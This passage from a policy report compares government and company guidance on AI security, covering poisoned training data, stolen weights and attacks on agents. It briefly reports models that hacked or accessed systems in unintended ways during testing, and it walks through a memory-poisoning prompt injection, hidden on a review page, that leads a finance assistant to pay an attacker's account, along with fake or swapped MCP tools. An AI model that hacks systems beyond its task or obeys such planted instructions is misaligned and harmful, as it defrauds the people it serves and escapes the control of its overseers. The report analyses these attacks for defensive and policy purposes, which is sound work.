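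The code says that developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoned examples only after training, if ever, so they should record the address of every page they scrape and the date and time they scraped it. This is more practical than most government advice, because an engineer can follow it without being able to recognise poisoned data. The date also shows whether the developer scraped a page before or after somebody poisoned it.

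Under the code, developers should guard against theft by protecting their models as assets and limiting how fast outsiders can query them. They should also publish hashes of any model components they release. A separate implementation guide applies the principles to four kinds of organisation, including a bank that uses machine learning to detect fraud and a company that offers a large language model to others. The guide often refers readers to OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST, so it serves partly as an index to existing advice.

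The ministry had always intended to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include many technology companies. ETSI published it as a technical specification in spring 2025 and as a full European standard, EN 304 223, at the start of 2026. Both versions are voluntary, so a "shall" in them binds only a company that claims to meet them. But a hospital that buys software can now cite the standard's number in a contract, which is much easier than copying out 13 principles, and an assessor can test a supplier against it. The standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a high-risk system complies with Article 15.

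### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

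The rule on modification would cover an intruder who edits the finished weights to add a backdoor, but it does not address poisoned training data, which changes the weights through an authorised training run.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The EU code is stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, within five days.

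New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable protections to reduce the risk of unauthorised access, even by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it now relies on a published framework that the developer writes. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

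These penalties are small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 1.3% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Under the EU's 3% rule, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million.

### China's numbers

China's rules for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion has to pass a security assessment and register the service. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. In 2024 a national standards committee published a technical document on how to carry out the assessment, and a national standard followed in November 2025.

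The 2024 document sets numerical thresholds, which Western guidance does not. A developer should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". Staff must then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword filters and classifiers must check a further sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

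An inspector could verify all of this in an afternoon, but the test targets banned content, much of it political. It would almost certainly miss a backdoor. Suppose a training set of 100 million documents contains the 250 poisoned ones that were enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The number that staff should expect to find among 4,000 is

4,000 × 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.01

so they would have about a 1% chance of reading even one. If they did, and recognised it, the dataset would still pass, because the threshold tolerates 160 bad items. The automated check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but a filter for banned content has no reason to stop at a trigger phrase and some gibberish. A rule can be exact, enforceable and still measure the wrong thing.

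### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after it became clear that powerful models could find and exploit software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category called "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies develop classified benchmarks to set the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it.

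A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The two sides can also choose those partners together. The order bars using this section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

One stated aim of the order is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but its later sections contain no instructions for developers on guarding model weights, and it doesn't mention poisoning. Its only safeguards for a developer's model are confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements on the government's access to it.

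The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June is more relevant to weight theft. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. RAND had said that a company probably couldn't reach SL5 without this kind of help. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to reach a particular security level.

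In August, the White House presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others with a framework detailing the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies agreed to it and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited access for employees, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a developer would have to maintain for a month the kind of access control that RAND recommends year-round.

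The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the review would not help the hypothetical firm that builds its spam filter on a downloaded model. Even if the framework did cover them, the review might not help the firm, because a benchmark of hacking ability isn't designed to find backdoors.

It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is. TechTarget pointed out that vendors that hold federal contracts, or are bidding for them, may not feel free to refuse. Developers that decline a voluntary review also know that the administration can make them suspend access to a model. It required Anthropic to do so for a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes its use of export-control powers in that case as a "kill switch".

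### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. The same day he signed an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three companies whose security guidance the earlier sections compared most closely, did not sign the accord.

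The accord has four layers, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
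4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Security here mainly concerns the danger that models pose to others. The signatories promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done so during testing. None of the four layers, as Mascellino reported them, mentions stolen weights or poisoned data. Depending on what the company had included in its controls, an auditor might still examine both, since a backdoor could make a model misbehave and a thief could run a stolen model without any controls.

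The third layer could be the most useful. Outsiders have mostly been unable to check what developers say about their own security, and six companies have now promised to allow audits. Under the accord, the companies set the standards for those audits and have agreed to meet regularly to work on them. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it states that laws might eventually make sense.

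Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

| Instrument | Whom it binds | From | On poisoning | On theft | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures "where appropriate" | The same, for attacks on confidentiality | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
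| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Checks for tampering, in the code of practice | Adequate security, with a list of measures in the code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | January 2025 | Records of where data came from | Access controls and query limits | None |
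| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Only unauthorised changes to weights | The developer's own published practices | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | August 2023 | Sampling for banned content | Not a main subject | Suspension of the service |
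| Executive Order 14409 | No developer | June 2026 | Nothing | An aim, with no duty for developers | None |
| September 2026 accord | Six companies, "morally" | September 2026 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | None |

### When a law makes a company follow its own document

California's SB 53 turns voluntary guidance into a duty to the extent that it gives legal force to a document the company writes. Since the start of 2026, a developer that promises to keep its weights on restricted servers and then copies them to a research machine may have broken the law as well as its word.

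A developer's legal risk depends on how specific its published commitments are. Suppose one developer publishes a framework that commits it to letting no more than 50 people read the weights and to having an outside team try to steal them twice a year, while another writes that it "limits access as appropriate". If the first developer lets in a 51st person, the attorney general can point to a broken commitment. The second could let in 500 and say that it found this appropriate. The first developer's lawyers will probably notice that it faces the greater legal risk, even though it is safer.

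Publication creates some pressure in the other direction, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the two frameworks, and the second developer may look worse. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework and protects employees who report certain dangers. But the law lets companies leave details out of the published version to protect trade secrets or security, so a reader can't always tell a vague policy from a redacted one.

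The EU code reduces this problem by setting minimum content for each company's framework. A signatory writes its own framework and chooses which attackers to defend against, but it must include insiders, and it must adopt the code's listed measures or explain how it achieves the same result. It must also give the framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information. The second developer's wording wouldn't be enough under the code.

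None of these laws refers to the documents that Microsoft, Google and Amazon wrote for engineers at other organizations. SB 53 covers frameworks closer to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so using Google's risk map or Microsoft's threat model remains voluntary. The hypothetical firm with 300 employees falls below every threshold, so it would break none of the AI security rules in the table if it never checked its scraped forum data for poisoning.

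US consumer-protection law could also cover companies' public promises. When seven companies made safety pledges at the White House in 2023, a commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices and could use documents from the promised testing as evidence. The same reasoning might apply to the 2026 accord. A company that announced an independent audit and never held one would risk action by the commission, but a weak audit would be much harder to challenge because the accord doesn't define a good one.

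### The argument over binding rules

Supporters of voluntary rules argue mainly that regulation would slow AI innovation and deployment. According to the June order, the US leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order proposes working closely with industry so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "trust and innovation are not in conflict" and "safety is how trust is earned".

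Some evidence supports keeping security advice voluntary. In 2019 Microsoft was already telling its engineers to measure their training data daily. The EU did not address data poisoning in law until 2024, and it will not start enforcing the rule before December 2027. Companies were also quicker than US agencies to describe the distillation campaigns. A 2019 law mandating the best defences of the time would have required Reject on Negative Impact, which a simple backdoor gets past.

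The case for binding rules starts with who decides how companies are overseen. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, an article for Brookings, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objected that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the companies' internal policies "serious efforts" with one structural limit: "Each company sets its own thresholds and its own level of transparency."

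Companies that lag behind are a problem for voluntary schemes. Meta declined the EU code, and an open-model developer with no reputation to protect could decline every such scheme. Distillers move on to the model with the weakest safeguards, as Zhipu reportedly did, so one careless company can also undo some of the work of others.

Verification is also difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said of the unpublished August framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a frontier AI bill, wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

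Some opponents of regulation also dislike the present arrangement. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could become "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. The suspension of the Anthropic model supports his complaint. Under a statute, a company could at least read the rules in advance and challenge a regulator that went beyond them.

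At a G7 meeting in mid-2026, AI companies offered to share oversight with governments through a common standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept, provided that officials and civil society take part and that somebody can enforce the standards. This arrangement would keep the companies' expertise, and it resembles how the EU code came about. It could also reproduce the EU's delays, because standards usually take longer when more parties have to agree.

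A legislature could now require most of the measures that protect weights, with little risk of choosing the wrong ones, because an inspector can check them. A law against poisoning could not sensibly require clean training data, because no developer can demonstrate that its data is clean. It could reasonably require the records in the UK code, which take little work to keep.

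## 2025 to 2026: the documents are rewritten for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and take several steps on its own to finish a task. Many agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. Most earlier guidance assumed that lastingly changing a model's behaviour required access to its training data or weights. But a web page that an agent reads while working can also have a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour.

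Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, explains why. Ordinary software treats outside text as data, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of text, and it may act on either. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a page or email the model will read, a method called indirect prompt injection.

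### A false note that waits a week

Suppose the finance office of our hypothetical 300-employee firm has an assistant that can browse the web, keep notes and prepare payments. On Monday an employee asks it when a supplier of office chairs is open. An attacker has added a sentence to a page of reviews, in white letters on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and telling any assistant that reads the page to remember the new account number. The assistant reads the page, answers the employee's question and saves the account number in its notes.

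A week later a colleague asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The assistant finds the account number in its notes and fills it in. The name and the amount are right, so the colleague approves the payment, and the money goes to the attacker.

The false number crosses four trust boundaries on the way.

| When | Boundary | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday | From the web page into the model's prompt | Mark the text as coming from outside |
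| First Monday | From the prompt into memory | Save the source with the note, or refuse to save instructions from outside |
| Second Monday | From memory into a new prompt | Bring the source back along with the note |
| Second Monday | From the model to the payment system | Refuse any account that is not in the firm's register of suppliers |

The two crossings in the middle exist only because the assistant has a memory. If nobody recorded the note's source, it reappears a week later looking like something the firm's own staff wrote. The last check is the most reliable of the four because it works even if an attack on the model fully succeeds. AWS put the same kind of check behind its shop chatbot.

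OWASP lists this attack as "Memory and Context Poisoning" in its top ten for agents. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) explains that an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, while a stored one can survive restarts and reinstallation unless somebody wipes the memory. The delay also makes the attack hard to trace, because the request that triggers it is unrelated to the page that planted it. Vectorize, which sells memory software for agents, reports success rates of 80% to over 99% in academic studies, though these depend heavily on the agent and its defenses.

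The false note works much like a backdoor, with the supplier's name as the trigger, but the model's weights don't change. A scan of the weights would find nothing wrong, and the maker's signature would still match. The attack is also easier than poisoning a training set, because the attacker needs only one page that one assistant reads and doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect the page and train on it.

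The effect is also easier to remove, because the firm can delete a note in seconds, whereas a developer has to retrain a model to undo the effect of a poisoned example. But somebody has to find the note first, and an assistant that serves 300 people may have saved thousands of notes.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon on agents

Microsoft tells teams to treat prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. Prompt assembly here means every step that fetches, changes, stores or reuses text, which covers the first three rows of the table. Microsoft treats any point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. It suggests keeping instructions apart from untrusted material, giving an agent only the tools it needs, and asking a person to approve actions that are risky or can't be undone.

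Microsoft also abandons the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood times impact. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. Under the new rule, a risk's urgency depends only on its impact, and its likelihood determines the kind of response. A person may handle rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. In 2021 the company rated training-data poisoning as low likelihood and high impact, so it should rank higher under the new rule.

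Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter page for engineers, turns some of this into tasks. Microsoft asks teams to map where the agent reads its memory and calls its tools, record each tool's permissions, and define which agents may trust one another. An engineer could later check whether the team had done these things. Microsoft acknowledges that these steps add development time and slow the system down.

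The advice on memory is less complete. Neither Microsoft document suggests how long an agent should keep a note, who may delete it, or whether the agent may use a note from a web page to decide where to send money. A team that follows them will know that its assistant's memory is dangerous but will have to work out the rules itself. Microsoft's suggestion to set "never do" limits early on would help. For our assistant, one such limit could be that it never pays an account that a person hasn't entered in the register.

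Under Google's principles for secure agents, an agent should have a human controller and limited powers, and people should be able to observe its actions and plans. In the finance office, limited powers would stop the payment, as long as the limit covers the account number as well as the amount. Observation would help afterwards if the log records which note the assistant used and which page it came from.

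Human control gives limited protection, since the colleague approved the payment after seeing a familiar name and a plausible amount. She would probably have stopped if the approval screen had shown that the account number was new and came from a web page, but that would have required the system to keep the source with the note.

Amazon's scoping matrix for agents sorts them by how much they can do without a person. They range from systems that can't change anything to agents that start tasks themselves. In between, some agents need approval for each action, and others carry out a task alone once somebody has asked for it. The safeguards increase from one kind to the next, as in Amazon's older matrix. The finance assistant is one of the more restricted kinds, since an employee approves every payment, but the matrix may make it look safer than it is because it doesn't measure how far outsiders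 can write to an agent's memory.

### Cisco's catalogue and the supply of tools

Cisco published the most detailed of the company documents in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 more specific variants.

Attacks on memory appear under several goals. Injecting a false note comes under "Persistence", which covers ways of keeping access to a system. Sabotage includes attacks on memory "anchors" and on the index that an agent uses to find its notes. Filling the memory until the system fails is an attack on availability. These distinctions are useful to a tester. For example, if an attacker tampers with the index, the agent may retrieve the wrong note even if every note is true.

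Cisco adds most on the supply chain of tools. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Each tool comes with a name and a description, which the model reads in order to decide when to use it. The description is therefore one more piece of outside text that can steer the model. Chang and colleagues distinguish 14 types of threat to MCP, in four groups:

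- text that misleads the model into making harmful calls,
- fake or altered tools,
- tools that leak data or reach files they shouldn't, and
- hidden code that runs when the agent loads or calls a tool.

In one of their scenarios, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with a higher priority. When an agent calls the database, it reaches the attacker's tool, which can copy the query and change the answer. In a "rug pull", a harmless tool gains users' trust and its maker then replaces it with a harmful version.

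Old safeguards work better against these attacks than against poisoned training data. A tool's code and description shouldn't change between approval and use, so a company can hash both when it approves the tool and refuse to run the tool if either hash no longer matches. This would stop a rug pull and expose the impostor with the borrowed name. It wouldn't help if the tool was already malicious when the company approved it, or if the tool runs on its maker's server, where the customer can't hash the code. Microsoft's advice to give each tool as few permissions as possible limits the damage in those cases, but doesn't cover how to check that a tool is genuine.

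Cisco's framework covers threats better than defences. Chang and colleagues write that each attacker's goal can be matched with controls, but that the first release "does not comprehensively capture these". For memory, the suggested defence is "memory hygiene", which an engineer couldn't check without knowing what it involves.

The framework also has two names for one code, which is a flaw in a catalogue that companies are supposed to use as a shared language. OB-005 is "Persistence" in the full list but "System Manipulation" in the passage that relates the framework to the EU's AI Act. A comparison table gives Cisco full marks on all seven dimensions, which Cisco chose, while NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each get one "yes". Cisco hopes to sell products to the people who read this table, so readers should check it against the other catalogues.

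### NIST's work on agents

NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and in January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) focused on flaws that come from the model rather than those that agents share with other software, such as weak logins. It listed indirect prompt injection, an attack through text at run time, and data poisoning, an attack through text in training. It also covered backdoors, and models that do harm without any attacker because they pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March.

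NIST's planned control overlays may be the most practical part of this work. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* (Huang, 2025) lists five that NIST proposed, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers of AI. Federal agencies already base their security programmes on this catalogue, so an overlay could reach them, and perhaps their suppliers, faster than a new document would. NIST planned to publish the first draft in early 2026.

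The Cloud Security Alliance had already released a comparable industry list in July 2025, a matrix of 243 controls that Huang helped write. The matrix assigns each control to whoever should apply it, such as the model's provider or an application's developer, and lists data poisoning and model theft among its threats. So for about a year, a company that wanted detailed controls for an agent would have found more in industry documents than in NIST's.

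Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. Two of the five authors work at NIST, and the others work at Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company. Cisco, which helped write the 2025 edition, has no author on this one. The draft uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI systems", as federal documents now do.

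NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and the defences against them. The draft has one index for attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agents. Cisco, OWASP and Microsoft use different names for attacks on memory, so a shared set of references would help here as much as it did with model extraction.

The 2025 edition covered poisoning at length but listed model extraction only for predictive systems such as spam filters. The new draft still classifies attacks by type of learning, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, a scheme that can cover both threats. The ten keywords in NIST's catalogue entry include data poisoning but not extraction or model theft. They are weak evidence of the draft's priorities, though, because they don't mention agents either.

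Extraction arguably belongs among the listed attacks on agents. Someone who distils a chatbot gets answers, perhaps with some reasoning, while someone who distils an agent can also record which tools it called, in what order, and what it did when one failed. A weaker model could learn the agent's whole way of working from these records. Some of the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026 involved users of programming tools.

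### What the June 2026 proof shows

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical result by Apostol Vassilev, the first author of its taxonomy. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that decide which requests a system will carry out.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapted a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The proof concerns a "checker", a program that reads a statement and a supposed proof of it, and accepts the statement if the proof is valid. For a prompt x that the policy blocks, and a number n, take the statement

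T(x, n): every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence in front. So T is true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.

Now write a program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x, n). This program consists of some fixed code, c bits long, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down:

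length of the program ≈ c + log₂ n

If c is 10,000 and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. Suppose it finds a prompt x and outputs it. Then a program of about 10,020 bits outputs x, although the checker has just accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. A sound checker can't accept a false statement, so the search never ends. Infinitely many statements of this kind are true, and the checker can't confirm any of them.

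Vassilev concludes that every policy has some adversarial prompt that will evade it, which goes further than the argument supports. The statements that the checker can't confirm are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and have no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. For example, the theorem also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which lets no attack through.

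The conclusion is probably right for a useful assistant, which can't block everything, but for more ordinary reasons. Vassilev gives the example of a user who asks how people break bank encryption. The user may want history, an academic explanation or instructions for an attack, and the filter's only input is the wording of the question. Vassilev also cites experiments in which attacks through prompts succeeded against agents almost every time.

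Nobody can avoid the problem by testing every prompt in advance. Models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

The result doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works or an estimate of how long the search would take. It covers only prompts, so it doesn't show that anyone can poison a training set or steal a model's weights. Companies can still limit what an agent can do. For example, if the payment system rejects unknown accounts, no wording on a web page will get the assistant to pay one.

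NIST recommends that companies search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth. This is sensible, though NIST doesn't suggest how often to search. Customers can now cite this advice when a supplier calls its guardrails unbreakable. Companies were already giving similar advice. AWS had told developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed, and Microsoft wrote that threat modelling for AI should limit the damage from a failure because perfect behaviour is not achievable.

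### Whether training data and weights have dropped out of sight

The shift is clearest in Microsoft's documents. Poisoning was the company's main worry in 2019, but its 2026 guidance lists five common assets to protect, and training data and weights are not among them. The list does include users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions.

| Document | Memory and tools | Training data | Weights and extraction |
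|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | Not covered | Poisoning is the greatest threat | Extraction, but not theft of the file |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Central | Poisoning named once, in a comparison with ordinary software | Model theft named once, in the same place |
| Cisco, 2025 | Several entries on memory and 14 threats to MCP | Poisoned data, altered labels and corrupted feedback | Extraction, but no separate entry for copying the file |

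Microsoft had reason to make the change, since most readers of the new guidance build applications on models that other companies trained. They can't inspect the training data and may never hold the weights, so a long chapter on either would be of little use to them. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, published in February 2026, shows that the company is still interested in the subject. Its short page on threat modelling also still refers readers to the 2019 document, but for advice on untrusted input to generative models, which that document was too early to cover properly.

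The omission matters for a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model and then gives it tools. The firm has to protect its training data, weights and agent, but the newest guidance covers only the agent well. The firm could easily assume that the 2026 document replaces the older one. Meanwhile, the older threats have become more serious, since the 250-document experiment and the largest known distillation campaigns both took place in the same two years.

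Cisco's catalogue covers agents without dropping other threats to machine-learning systems. It lists 22 types of supply-chain threat, including poisoned training data, tampered weights and malicious adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves). But 25 of its 112 attack variants are categories of harmful content, such as profanity and unauthorised legal advice, while four concern model theft and extraction.

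Chang and colleagues classify training-data poisoning under "Feedback Loop Manipulation", and two of its three variants concern the feedback that a model learns from after its initial training. This classification makes sense for agents, because companies can train an agent's next version on records of its work. If our firm fine-tunes its assistant on a year of past conversations, the false account number may end up in the weights, and deleting the note will no longer remove it.

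## How much of the gap company guidance fills: comparisons and evidence of use

Cisco gave its own catalogue the maximum score, and Chang and colleagues wrote that MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the problem. Several other groups, most with less to gain from the result, have also compared the documents. They mainly counted and sorted the documents' recommendations, which doesn't show whether anyone follows them.

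### From 7,000 recommendations to 258

The largest comparison is *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), from CSET at Georgetown University. It collects more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents by governments, standards bodies, industry associations, universities, think tanks and private companies. It then merges overlapping practices into a set of 258 on governance, safety, security, privacy and incident handling. Without this merged set, an organisation would need at least seven frameworks for roughly the same coverage, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*.

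CSET suggests using the result to find the practices that were most prominent across the documents. That is a sensible way to find the consensus, but the consensus can be wrong. Microsoft's 2019 list, NIST's draft of the same year and ENISA's 2021 catalogue all include Reject on Negative Impact, although its inventors had reported in 2008 that it misses targeted attacks. A count would include all three documents as separate support for the method, even if they all took it from the same paper.

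A follow-up, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* by Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), turns the 258 recommendations into 238 steps with 817 more detailed recommendations, and links them to 1,225 outside resources. The table shows its guidance on poisoning and theft.

| Subject | What the guide recommends | Resources it links to |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Scrutinise collected data, protect it from sourcing to disposal, and defend against "a range of data poisoning attacks" | OWASP, CISA, academic papers |
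| Stolen weights | Assess the threat, write a security plan, and consider protected hardware for weights on untrusted machines | RAND, OWASP, academic papers |
| Extraction and distillation | "Implement protections" against both | Academic papers |

None of these resources comes from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. CSET's researchers searched industry reports, and they cite a Google paper at another step, on checking where acquired software and models come from. Part of their funding came from a Google research award, so hostility to the company is an unlikely explanation. They evidently found more practical help with poisoning and theft elsewhere. Their choice shows which resources they considered useful, but they didn't test whether those resources work.

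The guide seems to treat weight theft mainly as a case of ordinary information security. It cites three of the 258 recommendations as sources for its step on weights, and one of those three also underlies its steps on networks, devices and source code. This approach is defensible, since most of the weight-theft methods RAND listed don't involve machine learning. But a team could apply the general rule to its customer database and overlook the weights file, which Microsoft's early lists also omitted.

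CSET found five faults in the existing guidance:

- There is too much of it.
- The sources overlap and sometimes conflict.
- The language is hard to understand.
- The documents set goals without explaining how to reach them.
- They give the same advice to very different organisations.

The 2025 framework was meant to help with the first three faults, and the follow-up deals with the missing detail, though it succeeds only partly on poisoning. Its instruction to defend against a range of attacks is no more specific than Google's "detect and remove", and the engineer has to look for the method in the four references beside it, three of which are OWASP pages. Crichton and colleagues say that the last fault remains and that somebody still has to adapt the advice to particular sectors and uses.

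### CoSAI's verdict on its members' guidance

In July 2025 CoSAI, the industry alliance that Google launched, published its own review, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*. It puts government frameworks under the heading "Structure with Gaps" and industry ones under "Practical but Fragmented".

CoSAI considers NIST's frameworks the strongest foundation for managing AI risk, but says organisations that use them often struggle to reduce the risks they know they face. One reason is that NIST's cycle of steps is based on ordinary software releases, whereas some companies update their models continuously. CoSAI also criticises CISA's "zero trust" security model, in which a system checks every request wherever it comes from, because the model includes no recommendations on AI.

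CoSAI finds different faults in the industry frameworks. OWASP's list for language models is easy to act on but covers only language models. MITRE ATLAS describes attacks well but gives defenders too little help in stopping them. Amazon's scoping matrix helps a customer work out who is responsible for what, but offers "limited tactical implementation details". When two frameworks use different words for similar things, security teams spend time reconciling the terms.

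These judgements are plausible and fit the examples in the earlier sections, but CoSAI doesn't explain how it reached them. The review includes no scores or tests, and it gives no verdict on Google's SAIF or Microsoft's threat model. CoSAI also says ATLAS has more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments", although MITRE marks some techniques as having worked only in research.

CoSAI is an industry body, and several of its members sell the "AI security products" that its review says businesses "urgently need". Two Amazon employees contributed to the review, yet it found that Amazon's matrix lacked detail, so it isn't simply advertising. Members have been slow to follow its main recommendation, to merge frameworks instead of adding more. A Cisco employee co-led the group that wrote the review, but Cisco published its own new framework five months later.

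### A crosswalk of public frameworks

West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared public frameworks in a crosswalk, which matches the parts of one document with the corresponding parts of another. The crosswalk uses the four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to the risks of AI. *Tech group provides 'crosswalk analysis' of AI governance frameworks* (Mitchell, March 2025) reported on the result.

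The crosswalk separates operational frameworks from policy statements. The operational frameworks are NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify. The policy statements include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed to at a summit in 2023, and White House executive orders. West and colleagues found that the two kinds complement each other, with advice ranging from ethics to testing and formal certification. They recommend simpler language, more actionable advice and separate tiers of guidance for different users.

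A company that must satisfy several of these frameworks could use a crosswalk to avoid doing the same work twice. But because the comparison uses NIST's own categories, it probably makes NIST's framework look more complete than a document with a different structure. It also leaves out company guidance, so it can't show whether companies supply what the public texts lack.

### A gap percentage that can't bear weight

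In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers went line by line through three public documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI and data protection toolkit from the ICO (the UK's data-protection regulator), and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, and recorded 136 concerns.

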